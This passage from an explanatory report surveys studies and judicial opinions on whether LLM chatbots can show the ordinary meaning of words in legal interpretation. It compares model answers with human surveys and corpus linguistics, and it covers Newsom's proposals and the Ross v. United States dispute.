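These reruns cover a handful of examples, mostly on models now several generations old, so they don't provide an error rate for current chatbots. The withdrawal of the original *Famiglio* model points to a more lasting problem, because the critics could not rerun the test on the system that produced the published answer.

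### Comparing models with people

Grimmelmann and colleagues call all of these failures a reliability gap, meaning that the method does not give consistent results. They distinguish it from an epistemic gap, in which a method does not measure what its users think it measures. Their example is a survey that asks people who eat breakfast cereal how hot the surface of the sun is. Careful sampling could make the survey perfectly repeatable, but it would measure people's opinions about the sun's temperature, not the temperature itself. Similarly, the figure of 94.72% in *Famiglio* was the model's estimate of the probability that "second" would be the next word in a particular sentence, not of the share of English speakers who would read the agreement that way.

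Purushothama and colleagues looked for an epistemic gap directly by comparing the models' answers with people's answers to the same questions. The earlier study had put their 138 scenarios to more than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States, with about 30 answers per scenario. They calculated how much of the variation in human opinion each model's probabilities explained, using a measure called R² that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (all). GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.60, followed by the instruction-trained version of the largest Llama model, at 0.52. No other model exceeded 0.5. Both top scores came from the plain yes-or-no question, which produced the models' best results.

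GPT-4's probabilities, converted to yes-or-no answers, matched the human majority in 83% of scenarios. Always answering that the policy covered the loss would have matched it in 61%. The 83% is slightly inflated because the researchers used the human answers to choose the cutoff between yes and no. Some of the misses were large. In one scenario, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her house. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water "from an internal source." GPT-4 assigned a high probability to coverage, but only 17% of people thought the policy covered the damage.

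Martínez drew a more favorable conclusion from almost the same figures in the experiment in *Traditional and Computational Canons*. He asked judges, lawyers, laypeople and LLMs yes-or-no questions about ordinary meaning, taken from real cases. Purushothama and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of the questions, and on 83% of those where laypeople had a clear majority view. Martínez concluded that, under controlled conditions, LLMs can match the consensus at least as often as the courts that decided the cases. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should be wary of a system that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when it is wrong.

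Both responses to the error rate are reasonable. An error rate of one in five would be unacceptable if the chatbot's answer settled the case. But Newsom proposed using it alongside dictionaries, so it is more useful to compare it with the tools judges already have, which do not perform especially well either. In a 2020 study, the Georgetown law professor Kevin Tobia, who is also one of Waldon's coauthors, asked some participants to judge whether various objects were vehicles using their own understanding of the word, and others to use a dictionary definition or corpus examples. Neither tool reliably reproduced the first group's judgments. Dictionary definitions tended to make the category too broad, while corpus examples steered people toward typical cases.

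Some models in Purushothama and colleagues' comparison may also have been trained on the human answers, which were published in 2023, and the researchers had not ruled this out. Reproducing published answers is much easier than predicting how people would understand a word that nobody has surveyed, which is what a judge would need. The models' true agreement with people may therefore be even lower than the comparison found.

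Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, tested models on questions with known answers. They took real contracts, hid a negotiated term, and asked laypeople, experienced lawyers, and LLMs to predict it from the rest of the document. Laypeople were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Lawyers were right 59% of the time and LLMs 88%. Differently trained models with different prompts consistently gave the same answers, and the models also did well on more than 100 other contracts. When the researchers changed terms elsewhere in a contract, the predictions moved in the direction the new terms implied.

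This is strong evidence that LLMs can extract useful information from a legal document, and it answers the complaint that nobody can check their interpretations. It is weaker evidence about ordinary meaning. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work and one-third from the particular contract's language. Accuracy was nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but fell to about 60% when the parties had agreed on something unusual. The models also did much better than laypeople at this task, which is an advantage if a court wants to know what two companies intended. But it doesn't show that the models understand words as ordinary readers would, which is what a textualist judge wants to know.

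### Newer models

Most of these experiments used models that companies have since replaced. Purushothama and colleagues deliberately chose relatively simple models to test Newsom's main reason for trusting LLMs, which is that they are pre-trained on an enormous amount of text. Their results count against that reason but are less informative about the chatbots a judge might use today.

Tests of more recent models on legal material have had mixed results. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme gave commercial models summaries of cases and asked which side should win. The models worked through a "reasoning" step before answering, but the same model sometimes gave different answers to an identical prompt. Picking a winner involves much more than the meaning of one phrase, and the cases were hard. Suttle and Lillis (2026), who reused some of them in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability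 of Large Language Models*, note that at least one judge had dissented in each. *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026) reports a test of constitutional reasoning on 19 models, some of them reasoning models. The models labeled fewer than 70% of the items correctly, and logically irrelevant features of the arguments influenced them heavily.

The most relevant test of a newer model is *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a follow-up by Dawson Petersen, Purushothama and Nathan Schneider. They adapted the insurance scenarios, collected new human answers and tried several wordings on GPT-5, with and without reasoning. With reasoning, GPT-5's answers changed fairly little when the wording changed, but they still did not correlate well with people's. *Speaking of Language* (2026), which reviews this research, also describes leading commercial models as less sensitive to wording than smaller ones but still capable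 of implausible yes-or-no answers.

OpenAI has released models since GPT-5 that may do better. But the follow-up suggests that prompt sensitivity, the problem Newsom's critics have documented most thoroughly, may be easier for developers to fix than disagreement with ordinary readers. The safeguards Newsom recommended, repeating a question and varying its wording, can expose an unstable model, but they would miss a stable one whose answers differ from those of ordinary readers.

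## Responses from textualist scholars and other judges

Most of the textualists and judges who have written about chatbots and ordinary meaning were responding to Newsom. Several wrote before Curl and colleagues published their article in May 2025, and no textualist appears to have answered it by name. These responses still bear on the article's argument, because some reject Newsom's proposal for reasons that have little to do with AI companies, while others like the proposal but share the article's concern about private control.

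### Lee and Egbert's case for corpus linguistics

The most developed objection from within textualism comes from Thomas Lee, a former justice of the Utah Supreme Court, and Jesse Egbert, an applied linguist at Northern Arizona University. They made it in a 2024 draft article, *Artificial Meaning?*, and a series of blog posts. Lee has promoted corpus linguistics for years, so he has a stake in how it compares with language models.

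*Corpus Linguistics, LLM AIs, and the Future of Ordinary Meaning*, published in Reason, says that textualists rely on ordinary meaning because judges can find it by transparent methods, it can fairly be attributed to the public that the law governs, and it should keep judges from following their own policy views. The article argues that chatbots fall short of these aims and that corpus linguistics can meet them.

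*Corpus Linguistics v. LLM AIs*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy, answers Newsom's arguments for LLMs. In response to his point about the size of the training data, it argues that an enormous collection can still be a poor sample of how the public talks. OpenAI has said only that its data come from the public internet, licensed sources, and users and human trainers, so nobody outside the company can tell whose language it meant to represent or how well it succeeded. Even a perfect sample would not have settled *Snell*, because Newsom needed to know to what extent people use "landscaping" for functional work that doesn't involve plants, and a chatbot does not provide that information.

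Newsom also valued a model's ability to take account of context. Lee and Egbert respond that this ability helps explain why a chatbot's sentences sound sensible but does not show that its claims about usage are accurate. They trace his confidence to a study by Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams, who asked GPT which objects count as vehicles under a rule against vehicles in a park and compared its answers with Kevin Tobia's surveys. After many attempts, Engel and McAdams found a prompt whose answers matched the surveys well for trucks, cars, buses and mopeds but poorly for wheelchairs, skateboards and toy cars, which are the objects a court might need help with. Lee and Egbert object that a prompt adjusted to fit part of one survey about one word may not work for other words.

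Lee and Egbert do not accept surveys as the true measure of ordinary meaning. They want evidence of what people have said or written. Most of the experiments compare a chatbot's answers with those of human participants, so even a chatbot that agreed perfectly with the participants might not satisfy Lee and Egbert.

They agree that chatbots are cheap and easy to use, but point out that corpora are also open to the public. This reply understates the difficulty that Curl and colleagues see in corpus research. Anyone can type a word into a corpus, but designing a good search and classifying the results take some training.

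Their strongest argument is about transparency, and *Snell* illustrates it. Lee and Egbert designed two corpus searches for the case, one to test whether people limit "landscaping" to plants and decoration, and the other to test whether people use the word when talking about installing in-ground trampolines.

In an invented example, a researcher doing the first search reads 200 sentences containing "landscaping." Of these, 120 are about plants, 50 are about walls, paths or drainage, and 30 are unclear. The judge learns that at least a quarter of the uses go beyond plants. The insurer's lawyer can then read the same sentences and argue that 20 of the 50 mention a wall near some landscaping, not a wall as part of it. If the lawyer is right, the share falls to 15%. ChatGPT's "yes" to Newsom came with no such figure and no set of sentences for the insurer to recount.

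The Volokh Conspiracy's *LLM AIs as Tools for Empirical Textualism* reports that Lee and Egbert asked ChatGPT Newsom's trampoline question 100 times. It answered yes 68 times and no 18 times, and the other 14 times it said the work could be landscaping under certain conditions. Like the results of Newsom's thirty queries, the 68% describes one model's answers, not public usage. In another conversation, ChatGPT switched from yes to no after Lee and Egbert told it that yes was incorrect and asked again, so it can hardly restrain a judge who objects to its answer.

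These tests weaken Newsom's position less than they seem to, because he had already dropped the trampoline question, and his general question in *Deleon* produced much more consistent answers.

Newsom counters that the people who compile a corpus also have discretion. Choi (2024), in *Computational Corpus Linguistics*, argues that the people who search a corpus make subjective and opaque judgment calls, and that a motivated interpreter can pick the method that supports a favored meaning. He adds that the traditional approach provides no clear line between correct and incorrect meanings.

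The invented example has both problems. The researcher had to decide whether a wall beside a flower bed counted, and could not tell from the numbers whether a quarter of uses is enough to make a meaning ordinary. People also seldom write about installing trampolines, so if the search for them found no passages with the word "landscaping", that might be because it found so few passages at all.

Corpus linguistics therefore still involves discretion, but it leaves a record that the other side can challenge, which is an advantage over a chatbot. Lee and Egbert would like corpus tools to be as fast and simple to use as chatbots. In *Ordinary Meaning in Legal Interpretation*, Gries (2026) proposes analyzing a corpus with embedding models, which represent words as lists of numbers. He expects this to be cheaper and more replicable than current practice. But a replicable method can still depend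 on arbitrary choices, as Grimmelmann and colleagues showed when they reversed a finding about "flood" by changing how they compared such lists.

Like Curl and his coauthors, Lee and Egbert conclude that chatbots are not reliable evidence of how people use words. Both groups object to proprietary algorithms and unrepresentative human raters. Lee and Egbert worry that outsiders cannot inspect the process and that its results do not represent the public, whereas Curl and his coauthors stress that a company could use its control to influence the law.

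An open model from a nonprofit developer would answer much of Curl's worry about company control, but Lee and Egbert would still object that it gives a conclusion instead of examples. Private ownership alone does not trouble them. Brigham Young University, a private institution, built several of the corpora that lawyers use. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), who are not writing as textualists, are closer to Curl. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, they warn that judges who ask LLMs for ordinary meaning shift the power to settle it from publicly accountable people to model designers.

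### Garner's welcome and Miller's sorting method

Other writers on legal interpretation were more enthusiastic. Garner, Scalia's coauthor, runs the legal-writing company LawProse. Soon after *Snell*, LawProse's *Judge Kevin Newsom’s Arresting Candor in a Momentous Opinion* predicted that people would remember the concurrence as the first significant use of AI in judicial decision-making. It praised the chatbots' account of what makes something landscaping and suggested that a chatbot might be a better "person on the street" than any one person. It also warned about hallucinations and advised caution. Garner's support is notable because he edits dictionaries, but the article doesn't test the chatbots beyond the answers Newsom printed, and much of it is about Newsom's prose style.

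Parker Miller, in *Extraordinary Meaning* (2025), a student article in the Georgetown Law Technology Review, tries to improve Newsom's method. Miller thinks a judge learns little by treating a chatbot as a dictionary that keeps changing. He would use the variation between its answers to find aspects of a question that the judge had missed. His procedure has three steps:

1. Ask the chatbot for the ordinary meaning of the term twenty times in a single prompt, with three sentences for each definition.
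2. Describe the facts briefly and have the chatbot sort the definitions into those that cover them and those that don't, with reasons.
3. Name the type of document, such as an insurance policy or a criminal statute, and ask whether any of the answers change.

When Miller tried this on *Snell*, ChatGPT placed the trampoline within 13 of its 20 definitions. He warns against reading the 13 as a vote, because another run would probably divide the definitions differently. He was more interested in the reasons. Several depended on whether a change had to be decorative or could be functional, and on whether it concerned natural or man-made features. The third step produced a consideration he thought a judge might overlook: whether landscaping has to be visible, given that an in-ground trampoline is largely meant to stay out of sight.

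Miller applies the same thinking to *Deleon*. Four of Claude's ten answers there mentioned using objects to block someone's path. Newsom would probably have ignored this detail, because he looked for what all the answers had in common. Miller thinks it may indicate that many people would count blocking a path as physical restraint. He thinks a judge might then look for more evidence, such as legislative history, though few textualists would welcome that suggestion.

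The method has technical weaknesses, some of which Miller reports himself. ChatGPT skipped one definition in the third step, and in another run it sorted its own loose summaries of two definitions instead of the originals. Twenty definitions from one prompt are also not independent samples, because the earlier ones can influence the later ones. This matters little if the judge wants ideas, but it means the method can't be used to measure how common a meaning is.

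Miller's procedure could meet Curl and colleagues' objection that the judge hands the decision to the chatbot. The chatbot suggests considerations, such as visibility, and the judge decides whether they have anything to do with landscaping, much as she would with an argument in a brief. Miller also wants judges to register their prompts and models in advance and to export the full transcripts, which would make it harder to hunt for a convenient answer.

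But the procedure does not address company control or post-training. All twenty definitions come from the same model, so they share whatever slant its developer gave it, and a judge would not notice a consideration that training had led the model to omit. Miller, one of the people who have done most to develop Newsom's idea, is most worried that a wealthy litigant might pay an AI company to adjust its model. He concludes, in agreement with Curl, that hallucinations and private control should rule out widespread use of LLMs for interpretation for now.

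### Three opinions about a dog in a hot car

In February 2025, judges on the District of Columbia Court of Appeals argued over ChatGPT in a published case, *Ross v. United States*. According to Judge Shanker (2025), Niya Ross left her dog, Cinnamon, in a parked car with its four windows open a few inches on a September afternoon when the temperature reached 98 degrees Fahrenheit. A passerby heard barking and called for help, and firefighters released the dog well before Ross returned. An animal control officer testified that Cinnamon looked fine but could have died if left in the car longer.

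The trial judge convicted Ross of misdemeanor animal cruelty. The appeals court reversed 2–1 because the prosecution had not proved how hot the car was or that the dog showed symptoms of heat distress. The government had argued that everyone knows a dog would suffer in those conditions. So the judges were disputing whether common knowledge could fill that gap in the evidence, not what a word meant.

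Judge Joshua Deahl, who dissented, asked ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in a car under those conditions for an hour and twenty minutes was harmful. The reply was that this was "very harmful." He then asked about an older case, in which the court had reversed a conviction for leaving a German shepherd outside for five hours at about 25 degrees. This time the reply was that it depended on several factors. Deahl thought both replies matched common sense and supported treating the cases differently.

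Shanker responded with his own example in a footnote to the majority opinion. The court had once held that prosecutors failed to prove a ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid was worth at least $1,000. ChatGPT estimated the car's value at $3,000 to $5,000, which suggested to the majority that the chatbot's confidence was a poor guide to whether evidence was sufficient. Deahl then asked ChatGPT whether the car was worth more than $1,000 *beyond a reasonable doubt*, and it said that this depended on the car's condition and mileage. The two answers are compatible, but each judge's question produced an answer that supported his side.

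Curl and colleagues overstate the disagreement in the case. They describe a range of attitudes, with the majority rejecting ChatGPT as a guide to common knowledge and Deahl relying on it most. But Deahl wrote that ChatGPT is "definitely not" a good proxy for common knowledge, because it can also name the forty-first element in the periodic table. He thought only that a belief is more likely to be common knowledge if it is true, and he called his use of the chatbot "color commentary."

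Judge John Howard joined the majority and wrote separately about AI in courts. He praised both colleagues for using ChatGPT to think through the case without delegating the decision to it. He was concerned about bias, but most of his examples involved confidentiality. For instance, a judge who uploaded briefs to a chatbot that trains on user data might reveal that she was on the panel before the court announced it. Curl and his coauthors worry instead that the company behind a chatbot could influence its answers.

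No judge in *Ross* appears to have changed his mind because of ChatGPT. This is modest evidence against Curl and colleagues' expectation that judges will defer to chatbots, since published opinions show only the uses that judges choose to disclose. Courts in some other countries have used LLMs more extensively, though more for drafting than for finding word meanings. Curl and colleagues report that judges at one Chinese court generate full opinions with LLMs, and that a Brazilian judicial decision drafted with ChatGPT cited precedents that did not exist.

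### The Harvard panel and Newsom's later work

Newsom defended a limited version of his idea at a September 2025 panel, according to Harvard Law School's account. He repeated that judges should not ask ChatGPT to answer the question in the case, and added that doing so feels wrong.

The panel discussed experiments by Carissa Chen, a doctoral student in economics at Harvard who was also studying law at Yale. Newsom's writing had prompted her to test whether LLMs could pass as ordinary readers. She put 100 questions from past interpretive disputes to 16 commercial models, in more than 800,000 queries. She found that answers changed over time and in response to irrelevant information, and concluded that the models failed her test. For example, telling a model that red is the best color in the world affected whether it called a tomato a vegetable.

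Joel Erickson, who helped design the experiment, acknowledged that the team should also test the more general questions Newsom prefers, though he expected similar results. Chen saw one possible use for LLMs. If many models agree across different prompts and conditions, as they do on whether a car is a vehicle, the agreement may indicate a meaning that people share. This use is sensible but limited, because parties seldom litigate meanings that clear.

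Alana Frederick, Newsom's law clerk, instead proposed that developers train a model on the results of experiments about how people understand language, then use it to predict how people would understand a new text. These results would be better evidence than general web text, and outsiders could check the model's predictions against new surveys. But somebody would first have to run a great many experiments.

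In *Meaning, Understanding, and Contextual Textualism* (2026), Newsom and Frederick distinguish a text's ordinary meaning from the way ordinary people understand it in context, according to Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (2026). In one of their examples, a railway requires tickets for animals, and a teacher boards with a basket of live snails. Snails are animals, but few passengers would think the snails needed tickets. Newsom and Frederick argue that readers bring unstated assumptions like this to every text, and that LLMs may help judges identify them.

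This is a more ambitious role for LLMs than listing how people use a word. Surveys of readers would be the natural way to test it, and even when GPT-5's answers were stable, they did not correlate well with people's. Curl and colleagues' objection would be stronger here, because the model would be supplying assumptions that appear nowhere in the legal text and that its developer had helped shape.
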